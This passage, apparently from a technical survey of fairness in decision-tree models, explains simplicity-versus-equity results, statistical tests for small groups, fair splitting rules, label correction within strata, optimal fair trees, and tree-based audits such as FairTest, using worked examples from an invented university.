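Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, prove a more general result about small models. They assume that an applicant's true merit $f(x)$ depends on their attributes $x$ and not on their group. However, members of group $D$ are less likely than members of group $A$ to have the attributes that go with high merit. With $\mu(x,A)$ and $\mu(x,D)$ for the shares of the population in each group with attributes $x$, the condition is

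$$f(x)>f(x')\quad\Rightarrow\quad\frac{\mu(x,A)}{\mu(x,D)}>\frac{\mu(x',A)}{\mu(x',D)}.$$

A simple rule sorts applicants into cells, each of which fixes the values of some attributes and ignores the rest, as a leaf of a decision tree does. Everyone in a cell gets the cell's average merit as their score, and the college admits applicants from the highest score down. Kleinberg and Mullainathan judge a rule by the average merit of those admitted (*efficiency*) and the share of them in group $D$ (*equity*).

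Their main theorem shows that for any simple rule that puts people of different merit in the same cell, some other rule is at least as good on both measures at every admission rate and better on both at some rate.

They illustrate the problem with a college that stops reading admissions essays. Suppose one leaf of its tree contains 100 applicants from each group. Sixty applicants from $A$ and 20 from $D$ have strong essays and a merit of 90, while everyone else has a merit of 50. Without the essays, all 200 get a score of 66. If the college draws 20 of them at random, it can expect an average merit of 66, with half of the places going to $D$. If it first admits the 20 applicants from $D$ with strong essays, the average is 90 and all the places go to $D$. With 100 places, admitting those 20 first and drawing the rest at random gives an expected average merit of 68.7 instead of 66, and about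 56 places go to $D$ instead of 50.

The proof shows that such an improvement is always possible. A cell that mixes people of different merit contains either members of $D$ who deserve a higher rank than the cell average or members of $A$ who deserve a lower one. Sometimes the new rule has to move only some of the people who share the same attributes.

A second theorem states that adding group membership to a simple rule that ignores it makes the rule more efficient but less equitable. In the example, average merit is 74 in group $A$ and 58 in group $D$, so a college that cannot see the essays has a reason to prefer applicants from $A$. If it could see them, group membership would add no information about merit. Kleinberg and Mullainathan connect this to a field experiment by Agan and Starr on laws that stop employers from asking about criminal records. Racial differences in callbacks grew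 after the laws took effect, possibly because employers substituted race for the missing information.

The first theorem does not imply that a larger group-blind tree will have a smaller gap. If the college simply read everyone's essays and had 80 places, it would admit all the applicants with strong essays, and only 25% of the places would go to $D$, compared with half if it drew from the whole leaf. The improved rule in the example uses group membership, which anti-discrimination law may forbid. Kleinberg and Mullainathan reply that colleges already consider some forms of disadvantage, such as where an applicant grew up. Their theorems assume that the merit scores are correct, so they do not cover a tree trained on biased admissions records.

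### Choosing among equally accurate models

Models can be almost equally accurate and still have very different gaps. In *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets*, Langlade, Ferry and colleagues (2025) searched for the largest gap in each direction among models close to the best one. They studied scoring systems, which add up points for an applicant's attributes, and decision diagrams, which resemble trees but allow branches to merge.

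One task was to predict which credit-card customers in Taiwan would default. The table gives the range of gaps in percentage points, with each gap equal to men's predicted default rate minus women's. A negative gap means the model predicts default more often for women. A model qualified if its error was at most 5% of the way from the best model's error to the error of a model that always gives the majority answer.

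| Type of model | Size limit | Range of gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring system | 15 coefficients | −18.5 to +7.7 |
| Scoring system | 9 coefficients | −9.8 to −1.7 |
| Decision diagram | 7 tests | −28.0 to +20.0 |
| Decision diagram | 4 tests | −27.3 to +19.7 |

The size limit greatly reduced the choice of scoring systems, and on average even the one most favourable to women predicted default more often for women than for men. The limit made little difference to the decision diagrams, which are closer to trees. Ordinary trees may offer less choice, because each test in these diagrams can combine several attributes. The figures are averages over five training samples of only 500 people, and the researchers measured the gaps on the same people they used to select the models. The ranges would probably be narrower for new customers.

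These alternatives matter in US disparate-impact cases, where a claimant can win by identifying an equally effective practice that does less harm. Langlade and colleagues suggest that if the law requires a very small model, and every accurate model of that size has a gap, business necessity could justify the gap. This seems reasonable if the law sets the size limit, but a lender that chose the limit itself should have to explain why it could not use a slightly larger model.

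*Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) reports that picking at random among equally accurate models gives a much less fair result than searching for the fairest one. Such a search can work even with small trees, as Jo, Aghaei and colleagues (2023) found in *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees*. Their depth-limited trees consistently reached almost equal rates between groups, but were about 4.2 percentage points less accurate than the best complex models under the same limit on the gap.

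### Allowing for chance in small groups

Before comparing two trees or two strata, an auditor needs to know how much of a gap could be luck. The usual 95% *confidence interval* for a gap between $n_m$ men and $n_f$ women, with observed rates $a_m$ and $a_f$, is

$$a_m-a_f\;\pm\;1.96\sqrt{\frac{a_m(1-a_m)}{n_m}+\frac{a_f(1-a_f)}{n_f}}.$$

With rates near 30%, the margin is about 25 points either way when each group has 25 people, and about 2.5 points when each has 2,500. The formula fails for very small groups. In the German stratum of five, the rates are 100% and 0%, so both terms under the root are zero and the formula gives a margin of zero around a gap of 100 points.

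*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses this formula only when at least 30 people in each group have each outcome. For smaller groups it uses a Bayesian method, which first treats all possible rates as equally likely, updates those probabilities with the observed counts, and draws many plausible pairs of rates from the result. If the middle 95% of the resulting gaps includes zero, the auditor cannot conclude that there is a disparity. For the German stratum, the method gives an average gap of 55 points instead of 100. About 2.9% of the plausible gaps fall below zero, just over the 2.5% that the test allows, so the test finds no clear disparity.

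Some groups are too small for the test to detect a disparity, however badly a model treats them. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that if a model refuses half of all applicants, the test detects a disadvantage in a group of 10 only if the model refuses at least nine of them. If the model refuses 90% of applicants, the test can't detect a disadvantage in a group of fewer than 35, even if the model refuses everyone in it.

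A fixed limit on the gap doesn't account for these differences. Ferrara and colleagues repeatedly divided the COMPAS reoffending records into training and test sets. For one small group, the gap exceeded a 10-point limit in about half of the divisions, while their test gave the same answer every time. In the Adult data, the fixed limit also missed a smaller gap in a group large enough to rule out chance.

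Testing many strata also raises the chance of a false alarm. If an auditor tests 16 strata at the 5% level and none has a real disparity, the chance of at least one false alarm is 56% if the tests are independent. Debelak uses the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. This reduces false alarms but makes real disparities harder to detect. In simulations with 500 people, the better of the two tests in *FairTree* detected a difference in prediction error 91% of the time when it affected a minority of 100 people, but only 32% of the time when it affected a minority of 50. A negative result for a group that small is therefore weak evidence of equal treatment.

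Strata that are too small to judge separately can still provide good evidence together. If 100 strata each have a margin of error of 25 points, the margin for their average is 2.5 points. A consistent 10-point disadvantage would be clear in the conditional score, though not in any one stratum. The largest gap in a single stratum is a better warning of severe local harm, but it needs its own interval and a correction for the number of strata searched.

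The limit for an acceptable result may also have to change with the population. Jafta and colleagues simulated audits in cities where outcomes cluster by neighbourhood for legitimate reasons. In such cities even a fair system has a disparity score above zero, and how far above depends on where people live. When an auditor took the limit from another population, the audit flagged up to 21% of fair systems instead of the intended 5%. Setting the limit by simulating fair decisions in the audited population reduced this to between 3.4% and 6.2%. The audit missed most unfair systems with either limit, and the share it detected fell from 27.4% to 22.4% with the simulated one.

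## Training trees to remove only the unexplained part

Most methods for training fair trees aim for a total gap of zero, with no exception for explanatory attributes. At the invented university, they would treat programme choice as another proxy for sex. A few methods do make an exception, either by correcting the training records within each stratum or by limiting the gap in each stratum while searching for the best tree.

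### Changing how a tree chooses its splits

Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy (2010), in *Discrimination aware decision tree learning*, scored each split not only by its information gain about the outcome but also by how much it reveals about the protected attribute. Write $\text{Gain}_y$ for the information gain about the outcome and $\text{Gain}_s$ for the gain about sex. *Fair Tree Classifier using Strong Demographic Parity* lists the three combinations they tried:

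$$\text{Gain}_y-\text{Gain}_s,\qquad \text{Gain}_y+\text{Gain}_s,\qquad \frac{\text{Gain}_y}{\text{Gain}_s}.$$

The difference and the ratio penalize splits that reveal sex. The sum rewards them, which makes sense only if a later step relabels leaves.

Splitting on programme gains 0.060 bits of information about the outcome. Half of the applicants are women, so the entropy of sex is 1 bit before the split. Within each programme, 80% of applicants are of one sex, so the entropy falls to 0.722 and the split gains 0.278 bits about sex. Subtracting this from the outcome gain gives a score of −0.218, and a learner that requires a positive score would reject the split. The formula does not account for whether someone has accepted programme as a reason.

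If test scores are also available, the penalty may only postpone the split. The table shows the scores for the simulated university with bias in both programme and sex.

| Applicants at the node | Split | Outcome gain | Sex gain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Score above 55 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.47 |
| All | Programme | 0.06 | 0.28 | −0.22 |
| Scores above 55 | Programme | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
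| Scores above 55 | Score above 85 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Scores from 56 to 85 | Programme | 0.65 | 0.28 | 0.37 |

An ordinary learner splits at 55, then on programme, then at 85 for medicine. With the penalty, the learner splits at 55, then at 85, then on programme. Both trees accept computer science applicants above 55 and medicine applicants above 85, so they make the same decisions and have the same 18-point gap, of which 6 points are unexplained.

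The later step, *leaf relabelling*, does change decisions. For each leaf of the finished tree, the program calculates how much flipping the leaf's label would shrink the gap and how much it would reduce accuracy. It then flips the leaves with the best ratio of gap reduction to accuracy loss first, until the gap is small enough. In the penalized tree, the applicants scoring from 56 to 85 occupy two leaves, one for each programme. Flipping either leaf closes the whole 18-point gap and raises the error rate from 2% to 15%.

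Relabelling works best when leaves contain mostly one sex, so rewarding splits that produce such leaves can help. Suppose a leaf of the university's tree holds 50 women and 50 men, and the university accepted 40% of these 100 applicants. Switching the leaf's label from "reject" to "accept" adds 20 errors and leaves the gap unchanged, because it admits equally many women and men. If a further split puts 45 of the women and 5 of the men in one leaf and everyone else in another, and both leaves have the same 40% acceptance rate, switching the first leaf adds 10 errors and moves the gap by 4 points in women's favour.

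Jo and colleagues report that Kamiran's team generally got the best results from the sum with relabelling, while van der Linden and colleagues report that the team saw no significant improvement from the mixed splitting rule. Both accounts can be right if most of the benefit comes from relabelling. Jo and colleagues also point out that the method subtracts one group's rate from the other's and checks only that the result is not too high. If the check is set up to protect women, it would therefore not flag a tree that strongly favours them.

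### Later rules for fair splits

In *Fair Forests*, Raff, Sylvester and Mills (2018) use the difference alone, with Gini impurity rescaled to run from 0 to 1. On this scale, the programme split scores 0.07 − 0.36 = −0.29. *Fair Forests* calls this the first method for growing fair trees, although Kamiran's team had tried the same subtraction with entropy eight years earlier.

On both the Adult data and the German credit records, the random forests trained with the new rule almost certainly gave everyone the same prediction. On the Adult data, the forest had no gap between men and women, compared with 30 points for an ordinary forest, but its accuracy fell from 85.0% to 75.3%. About 75% of the people in the data have low incomes, so predicting a low income for everyone would do just as well. On the German records, the forest's accuracy was exactly 70%, the share of applicants with good credit,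 and it stayed at 70% whichever attribute the researchers protected.

The penalty also affected the wrong attributes. In the Adult forest, education and capital gains lost much of their importance, while relationship status, the explanation Žliobaitė and colleagues doubted most, remained the most important attribute.

*Fair Tree Classifier using Strong Demographic Parity* lets the user choose how much weight to give to fairness. Its criterion, called SCAFF, is

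$$(1-\Theta)\,\lvert 2\,\text{AUC}_y-1\rvert-\Theta\,\lvert 2\,\text{AUC}_s-1\rvert,$$

where the two AUCs measure how well the tree's scores separate accepted from rejected applicants and men from women. A weight $\Theta$ of 0 ignores fairness, and a weight of 1 ignores accuracy. For a single two-way split, each term in bars is just a difference between two shares. At the university, 72% of accepted and 41% of rejected applicants chose computer science, a difference of 0.31. For men and women the difference is 0.6. The learner would therefore split on programme only if $\Theta$ were below about 0.34.

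In tests with random forests on the Adult data, SCAFF gave better combinations of accuracy and fairness than the three earlier criteria. It can also protect several attributes at once, such as sex, race and age. But it is designed to equalize scores across whole groups, so no value of $\Theta$ separates explained from unexplained differences.

### A limit at every test

Quintanilla and Van Horebeek build on their theorem that a tree satisfies statistical parity if every test divides the groups alike. Their learner, C-LRT, replaces the penalty with a limit, $c$. At each node it takes these steps:

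1. For each attribute, fit a logistic regression that predicts the outcome from that attribute alone.
2. While fitting, keep the covariance between the regression's score and the protected attribute between $-c$ and $c$.
3. Split on the attribute whose regression makes the fewest errors.

The score is $\theta_0+\theta_1x$ for an attribute $x$, so its covariance with sex is $\theta_1$ times the covariance of $x$ with sex. The learner can meet a strict limit on this covariance only by reducing the slope $\theta_1$ or choosing an attribute unrelated to sex. At the university, programme (1 for computer science) and sex (1 for men) have a covariance of 0.15. An unrestricted regression on programme has a slope of 1.30. A limit of 0.05 would cut that slope to 0.33 but would not affect the regression on test scores.

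This also explains why the strictest limits often produced single-leaf trees, which give everyone the same answer, in Quintanilla and Van Horebeek's experiments. They ran C-LRT 30 times on each of four data sets: the Adult and COMPAS records, a survey of US law students, and the firefighters' exam results from *Ricci v. DeStefano*. Stricter limits made the trees fairer and less accurate, as intended. But a tree that rejects everyone scores as perfectly fair on one of the fairness measures, the ratio of the groups' favourable rates, so some of the measured improvement at strict limits comes from such trees. Single-leaf trees were rare at some intermediate limits, and fairness was still much better than without a limit.

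A test can split the groups differently even when the covariance is zero. If men and women worked the same hours on average but men's hours varied more, the covariance would be zero, yet a test for working over 50 hours would select more men.

All these splitting rules could exempt programme by measuring only what a split reveals about sex among people *in the same programme*. A split on programme reveals nothing more about their sex, so its penalty would be zero, while a split on hair length would still be penalised. The learner could then split on programme, but it would still take each programme's acceptance rate from the biased records.

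### What happens when a method removes the whole gap

Programme choice explains 12 points of the university's gap. If a method forces the total gap to zero, the unexplained part becomes 0 − 12 = −12 points, which disadvantages men about as much as the original gap disadvantaged women.

One way to reach equal totals is to accept 30% of each sex, shifting the rates by the same amount in both programmes:

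| Programme | Reference rate | Women accepted | Men accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 20% | 26% | 14% |
| Computer science | 40% | 46% | 34% |
| Total | 30% | 30% | 30% |

A group-blind tree that uses only programme and test score cannot favour women within a programme in this way, because score is unrelated to sex. It can close the gap only by making medicine easier to enter relative to computer science, as relabelling did in the simulation. Men and women in the same programme then have equal chances, but the tree no longer reflects the real difference in difficulty between the programmes.

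Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy (2013), in *Techniques for Discrimination-Free Predictive Models*, state that they assume no attribute justifies any of the gap. They describe several ways of removing it from the training data. In their example, four of five men and two of five women have high incomes. One method, *massaging*, first trains an ordinary classifier to estimate each person's chance of a high income. It then relabels the low-income woman with the highest estimate (66%) as high-income and the high-income man with the lowest (76%) as low-income. Three people of each sex are then labelled high-income, so the gap falls from 40 percentage points to zero.

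*Reweighing* weights the training examples and leaves their labels unchanged. High-income women make up 20% of these ten people. If sex and income were unrelated, they would make up 30%, since half the people are women and 60% have high incomes. Each high-income woman therefore gets a training weight of 30/20 = 1.5, and each high-income man gets 30/40 = 0.75.

Žliobaitė and colleagues tested massaging and a related resampling method on real records. On the Adult data, massaging reduced the total gap to zero. But when they treated marital status as explanatory, the unexplained part was strongly negative, meaning that massaging had created a bias against men. The same happened to a lesser degree with weekly hours and age, and with education level in the Dutch Census data. The marital status result is the largest, but it depends on accepting marital status as a reason for lower pay, which few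 people would do. The results for hours and education are weaker but more convincing evidence of overcorrection.

### Correcting the records within each programme

Žliobaitė and colleagues correct the labels and then train one tree on all the records. Training a separate tree for each programme could avoid overcorrection, but they decided against it because each tree would have less data and the labels within each programme would still need correcting.

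Their first method, *local massaging*, works as follows:

1. Divide the training records by the explanatory attribute.
2. In each stratum, set the correct acceptance rate to the average of the men's and women's rates.
3. Train a classifier on that stratum and use it to rank the women and the men separately.
4. Relabel the highest-ranked rejected women as accepted until the women's rate is correct.
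5. Relabel the lowest-ranked accepted men as rejected until the men's rate is correct.

The number of people to relabel in each group is the group's size times the difference between its rate and the correct one. For women in medicine, that is 800 × 5% = 40.

| Programme | Sex | Accepted before | Relabelled | Accepted after | New rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Women | 120 | +40 | 160 | 20% |
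| Medicine | Men | 50 | −10 | 40 | 20% |
| Computer science | Women | 70 | +10 | 80 | 40% |
| Computer science | Men | 360 | −40 | 320 | 40% |

In total, the method promotes 50 women and demotes 50 men. The new records contain 240 accepted women (24%) and 360 accepted men (36%), which leaves only the explained gap of 12 percentage points.

Relabelling people near the borderline makes sense if the bias was a fixed bonus or penalty, because it then changed the result only for borderline applicants. In the simulated university, a fair cut-off for medicine is 80, so the wrongly rejected women are those who scored from 81 to 85, or 5% of the women applying to medicine. If the classifier ranks people by test score, local massaging relabels exactly these women. A tree trained on the corrected records can then learn the fair cut-offs of 80 and 60.

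If the interviewers had instead rejected some women at random, the method would still produce the right totals, but it would promote borderline women rather than the excellent ones who had been rejected.

The second method, *local preferential sampling*, keeps every label and changes how often each record appears. Among women, it deletes rejected applicants near the borderline and duplicates accepted ones near it. Among men, it does the reverse. The published algorithm makes half as many deletions as massaging would make relabelings, and the same number of duplications, which seems to be a slip. For women in medicine, it would make 20 of each, giving 140 acceptances among 800 records, or 17.5%. Reaching the correct 20% takes 40 of each.

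Both methods require applicants' sex to prepare the training data, but the finished tree makes decisions without it. Žliobaitė and colleagues also tried a simpler approach that does use sex to make decisions. It ranks men and women with separate classifiers and accepts the correct share of each. This did worse with decision trees, which give everyone in a leaf the same score and so rank people only roughly.

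### Results on census records

Žliobaitė and colleagues trained trees on the corrected records, again treating one attribute at a time as explanatory. In the Adult data, both local methods reduced the unexplained part to nearly zero without creating a bias against men, except when massaging was used with relationship status as the explanatory attribute. The local methods also worked when the researchers clustered people by several attributes at once, but the global methods again overcorrected.

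The methods worked less well on the Dutch Census data, where some of the unexplained gap remained. Žliobaitė and colleagues say this is because they designed the methods for data in which other attributes strongly reveal sex, and few do in the Dutch records. This explanation is incomplete, since the correction is meant to equalize the labels in every stratum however weak those links are. The remaining gap must therefore arise largely when the tree learns from the corrected records. The researchers leave this possibility open, writing only that they "anticipate" equal rates in the tree's predictions.

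Accuracy fell by at most 5%. The researchers measured it against the original records, which still contain the bias, so even an ideal correction should lose some accuracy. At the invented university, local massaging changes 100 of 2,000 labels, so a tree that reproduced the corrected decisions perfectly would score only 95% on the original ones. A loss of this size does not mean the tree has become worse at recognizing able applicants.

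### Searching for the best tree under a limit

An alternative to correcting the records is to search all trees up to a certain depth for the most accurate one that keeps the gap below a limit. This avoids some of the mistakes of greedy splitting. In the simulated university, a greedy tree with two levels of splits has an error rate of 9.5%. The best tree of that depth splits on programme first and then on test score. It makes the same decisions as the three-level greedy tree, so its error rate is 2%.

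Jo and colleagues do this with *mixed-integer optimization*, in which a solver chooses whole-number variables to maximize a quantity while obeying a set of linear constraints. In their method, FairOCT, the variables record which attribute each node tests, which label each leaf has and which path each person takes. The solver maximizes the number of correct predictions. To enforce conditional statistical parity, it also has to satisfy

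$$\bigl|P(\hat y=+\mid e,m)-P(\hat y=+\mid e,f)\bigr|\le\delta\quad\text{for every stratum } e.$$

The largest gap allowed is $\delta$. With more than two groups, the constraint applies to every pair. A gap favouring men in one stratum cannot cancel a gap favouring women in another, as it can in the conditional score.

The researchers tested this constraint on 6,172 COMPAS records, with race as the protected attribute and the number of prior crimes as the explanatory one. They tried trees with one, two and three levels of tests and values of $\delta$ from 0.01 to 0.55, and gave the solver three hours per tree. At depth 3, the solver ran out of time before proving it had found the best tree, which is probably why the deeper trees did little better than the shallower ones.

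None of the other methods in the study could enforce conditional parity, so the study can't compare how much accuracy each method loses under this constraint. The trees' 4.2-point accuracy disadvantage against complex models comes from tests of other fairness definitions. It also covers only the range of group gaps that both kinds of model reached, and the complex models rarely came close to parity.

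Strict limits can reduce accuracy substantially. Across the COMPAS experiments, accuracy ranged from 55% to 68%. In Quintanilla and Van Horebeek's version of the data, about 53% of people did not reoffend, so a tree with 55% accuracy does hardly better than predicting that no one will reoffend.

The constraint also applies only to the training data. If a stratum contains three people from one group, the constraint makes the tree treat those three almost the same on average as the other group, but this is little evidence of how the tree will treat new people from that group in the stratum.

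### Making the search faster

The time limit matters because the number of possible trees grows very quickly with depth. Aghaei, Azizi and Vayanos (2019), in *Learning Optimal and Fair Decision Trees for Non-Discriminative Decision-Making*, penalized unfairness instead of setting a fixed limit on it. Jo and colleagues found that FairOCT performed about as well as this method for overall parity and was at least ten times faster. Much of its speed comes from representing a tree as a network through which people flow from the root to a label, an approach Aghaei, Gómez and Vayanos (2021) presented in *Strong Optimal Classification Trees*. They report that solving the problem this way is 31 times faster than earlier mixed-integer methods. Even so, Jo and colleagues had to train on only 2,700 of the Adult records.

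Van der Linden and colleagues use *dynamic programming*, which solves small parts of a problem once and reuses the answers. Their program calculates how large or small the final gap could still become. It cannot keep only the fairest version of each branch, because a branch favouring men may be harmless if another favours women by as much.

Suppose one version of a branch adds 5 points to the gap, another adds 12, and the rest of the tree can add between −3 and +2 points. The final gap will be between 2 and 7 points with the first version and between 9 and 14 with the second. If the first also makes no more errors than the second, the program can discard the second. This method is several orders of magnitude faster than mixed-integer optimization and often finds the best tree within seconds.

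But it limits only the total gap. To enforce conditional parity, it would have to track a separate gap for every stratum. It could then safely discard a version of a branch only if another version were at least as good in every stratum. This would happen less often, so the search would be slower.

### Equal rates within a programme can still be the wrong rates

The main weakness of the conditional constraint is that it allows any rate in a stratum as long as men and women share it, and a faster search would not fix this. In the simulated university, the best two-level tree already treats men and women in the same programme alike. It satisfies the constraint even with $\delta=0$, so FairOCT would return it unchanged, with its 6 points of bias against women.

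Local massaging avoids this by correcting the rates before training. An optimal-tree method could do the same with one more constraint per stratum:

$$\bigl|P(\hat y=+\mid e)-r(e)\bigr|\le\varepsilon,$$

where $r(e)$ is the reference rate and $\varepsilon$ is the largest deviation allowed. This is linear in the same variables, so the solver could handle it. With $\varepsilon=0$ and reference rates of 20% and 40%, the solver would move the cut-offs to 80 for medicine and 60 for computer science. The gap would fall from 18 points to the 12 that programme explains.

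On the original records, the new tree's error rate would be 5% instead of 2%. A developer who compared the two trees only by accuracy on past decisions would choose the biased one.

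## Using trees to find disparities that averages hide

An auditor can grow a tree to look for group gaps in any model's decisions, even if the model is not a tree. The auditor needs only a table of each person's attributes, group and decision. In the example Liu and colleagues constructed, women lead in one employment sector, men lead in the other, and the total gap is zero. A tree that splits on sector reveals both gaps. With dozens of attributes, though, the auditor needs a way to choose which splits to try, and some of the gaps found will be due to chance.

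### A tree that searches for gaps

Tramèr, Atlidakis and colleagues (2015), in *FairTest*, describe software that automates this search. Instead of the split that best predicts the outcome, FairTest picks the one after which the outcome depends most strongly on the group. For a split into parts $D_1,\dots,D_k$, the score is

$$\text{Score}=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}A(D_i),$$

where $A$ measures the association between group and outcome within a part. $A$ can be the gap itself or *normalized mutual information*, which is the information gain from splitting the part by group, divided by the smaller of the two entropies (of group and of outcome). FairTest takes the split with the highest score and repeats the search in each part. It stops when no split scores higher than the undivided part. By default it also limits the tree to five levels and discards parts with fewer than 100 people.

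At the invented university, men lead by 22 points overall and by 10 in each programme, so FairTest would not split on programme. It would split on employment sector if each sector had enough people, because the gap is zero overall but more than 20 points within each sector.

FairTest's search is greedy, so it can miss a gap that depends on two attributes together. Suppose men lead by 20 points among young people in the north and old people in the south, and women lead by 20 points among everyone else. If the four groups have the same size and make-up, splitting on age or region alone reveals no gap, so FairTest stops at the root.

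One case study concerns the office retailer Staples, which offered online discounts to customers who lived within about 20 miles of a rival's store. Tramèr and colleagues simulated this rule with US census data and compared people with incomes below and above $50,000. Across the country, 6% of each group paid the higher price, but among white Californians, 8% of the poorer group and 4% of the richer group paid it. Among black men in New York, the figures were 4% and 1%.

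These gaps would disappear completely if the explanatory variable were whether a customer lives within 20 miles of a rival, because the simulated price depends only on that. FairTest can locate the disparity, but whether competition justifies it is a legal or policy question.

In the Adult data, men are about 19.5 percentage points more likely than women to have a high income. FairTest found a wider gap among people with at least an academic associate degree, where 24% of women and 54% of men have high incomes. (The researchers read the data's education codes as years of schooling.) But the relative disparity is smaller in this group, where women are 44% as likely as men to have a high income, compared with 36% in the data overall. Among people aged 47 or over whose education ranges from a high-school diploma to a vocational associate degree, 12% of women and 44% of men have high incomes,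 a larger disparity than the overall one by both measures.

### Declaring an attribute explanatory

FairTest accepts explanatory attributes at two stages. An auditor can declare them at the start, and the tree then searches for gaps that remain among people with the same values for those attributes. The auditor can also add one after finding a gap, to see whether it explains the gap. The table shows three cases.

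| Data | First result | Explanatory attribute | Result with the attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley admissions | 32% of women and 48% of men got in | Department | No significant gap overall; one department favoured women, 85% to 63% |
| Predicted hospital visits | Errors rose with age | Confidence of the prediction | Almost no link with age for confident predictions, but a link remained for the others |
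| Film recommendations | Men and older users got higher-rated films | Average rating of films the user had already rated | No significant difference by sex; a weaker link with age |

In the hospital case, the explanatory attribute identifies a cause of the disparity but doesn't justify it. Among patients who had needed urgent care, the average error was 1.07 for people aged 61 to 99 and 0.33 for younger people. An insurer could hardly defend worse predictions for older customers by citing the model's low confidence. Tramèr and colleagues instead use the finding to suggest a remedy, adjusting premiums only where the model's confidence is high. That would cover about half of the people in their data.

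The film result has a more innocent explanation, since some people like films that others rate poorly. The correlations were also small to begin with, at 0.02 for sex and 0.10 for age. Still, past viewing is a good measure of taste only if earlier recommendations did not steer men and women towards different films.

### Gaps that appear by chance

A search through many subgroups will find large gaps even if none are real. Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 separate subgroups, each with 50 men and 50 women, and everyone has a 30% chance of approval. About 50 subgroups would show a significant gap at the 5% level, and the largest gap would be around 30 points. Real searches can be much larger. In a version of the Adult data with 15 attributes, Tramèr and colleagues counted about 84,000 subgroups of at least 100 people, each defined by up to five attributes. With 40 attributes, there were more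 than 200 million.

FairTest follows the tree to limit how many subgroups it examines. In a comparison on the Adult data, it found gaps as large as those from a random search while examining one-eighth to one-quarter as many subgroups. It also grows the tree on one half of the data and tests its subgroups on the other half, where a gap that arose by chance is unlikely to recur.

The tests themselves still need a correction for their number. FairTest uses the *Holm–Bonferroni* method, which works with p-values. A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if no real disparity exists. With $m$ subgroups, the method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them in turn with

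$$\frac{0.05}{m},\quad \frac{0.05}{m-1},\quad \dots,\quad 0.05.$$

The Holm correction checks p-values from smallest to largest, stops at the first one that exceeds its limit, and accepts only the gaps before it. With p-values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, the limits are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05, so all three gaps pass. The Bonferroni correction would apply the 0.017 limit to all three and accept only the first. Both methods keep the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%.

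57 of the 108 subgroups that the tree proposed in the Adult data passed this test, as did 100 of 224 in the Staples simulation. The others may include real disparities that were too small to confirm. When the researchers added ten disparities to simulated data on about a million people, FairTest reported no false disparities and reliably found strong effects on a few hundred people, but it often missed weak effects in small groups.

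Trying out explanatory attributes creates the same problem. Once an auditor has seen the first results, the test data no longer provide an independent check on the next idea. An auditor who tries 20 irrelevant attributes may find one that makes a gap insignificant by chance. The auditor therefore specifies the number of planned investigations in advance, and FairTest reserves separate test data for each. This reduces sensitivity somewhat. In the Staples simulation, FairTest reported 21 subgroups with one planned investigation, 15 with two and 13 with three, though the worst-affected subgroup stayed the same.

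A gap that loses significance after conditioning may still exist. For Berkeley, the interval for the conditional gap ran from about 4 points in men's favour to 11 in women's, which is consistent with a modest bias in either direction.

### Scoring attributes by their effect on the gap

*Fair Feature Importance Scores for Interpreting Decision Trees* (Little, Lina and Allen, 2024) gives auditors a way to measure which attributes contribute most to a tree's group gap. It adapts a standard importance measure, which adds up how much each attribute's splits improve the predictions, by adding up how much the splits change the gap instead.

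Everyone in a node gets the same prediction, so there is no gap inside a single node. The score therefore uses pairs of nodes. For a test at node $t$, it compares the gap across $t$ and its sibling with the gap across $t$'s two children:

$$\text{Score}_j=\sum_{t\text{ splits on }j}w_t\,\bigl(B(t\text{ and sibling})-B(\text{children of }t)\bigr).$$

Here $w_t$ is the share of people who reach $t$, and $B$ is the size of the gap when each person's prediction is the favourable rate in their node. At the root, the first $B$ is zero. A negative score means splits on the attribute tend to widen the gap. The last step rescales the scores so that their absolute values add up to 1.

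In the university's programme-only tree, the children of the root have a gap of 15.6 points, so programme scores −0.156 before rescaling and −1 afterwards, the worst score possible. Yet programme choice explains 12 of those points. A university with fair interviewers could have the same tree and the same score even if its whole gap were explained. A strongly negative score is therefore not evidence that an attribute is unjustified. Little and colleagues acknowledge that their score "does not indicate if features are fair or unfair".

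The scores also do not add up to the tree's gap, unlike the contributions from the node-by-node derivation. In the credit tree with the invented pass rates, the loan test scores −0.71, the balance test −0.05 and the age test +0.25, assuming equal numbers of men and women and a tree that reproduces its training labels exactly. In the derivation, the loan and balance tests each add 7.2 points to the gap, and the age test adds nothing. The age test gets a positive score because men and women pass it at equal rates, while the nodes just above it have a 9-point gap.

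In simulations with 12 attributes, single trees, boosted trees and random forests all gave negative scores to attributes related to the group and positive scores to those unrelated to it. In real data, the attributes with the most negative random forest scores were being married in the Adult data and having more than three prior offences in the COMPAS reoffending records. Removing the one or two attributes with the worst scores generally reduced the gap, but it made little difference in the Adult data, where other attributes carry much of the same information.

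Little, Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Feature Importance Scores via Feature Occlusion and Permutation*, extend the idea to any kind of model. Both of their scores have the form

$$\rho_j=B(\text{model retrained without the information in }j)-B(\text{original model}).$$

The *permutation* version shuffles the attribute's values among people before retraining, and the *occlusion* version deletes the attribute. The researchers warn that the permutation score may miss an attribute's contribution if other attributes carry the same information about the group. Deleting one attribute from a full model has the same weakness, as Goethals and colleagues found when they removed marital status but kept relationship status.

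To save computing time, the occlusion version trains 2,000 small models, each on a random fifth of the people and a fifth of the attributes. It then compares the average gap in the models without the attribute with the average gap across all 2,000. This should also help with stand-ins, since each one is missing from about four in five of the models. But the result describes a collection of small models, which may use an attribute differently from the model under audit.

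In the Adult data, being a husband had the most negative score. Weekly hours also scored as biased, though they were important for accuracy. The score cannot show that hours are the more acceptable reason for higher pay.

### Describing the group a model treats worst

FairTest and the importance scores start from a known group, such as women. Bajaj, Chu and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing Unfair Models by Mining Interpretable Evidence*, search for the group itself. They look for a set of people $G$, within chosen size limits, that maximizes

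$$P(\hat y=+\mid\text{not in }G)-P(\hat y=+\mid G).$$

A numerical search first finds the group using a weighted sum of a few attributes. A decision tree then learns to separate its members from everyone else, and pruning makes the tree as small as the size limits allow. The pruned tree describes the group in simple rules.

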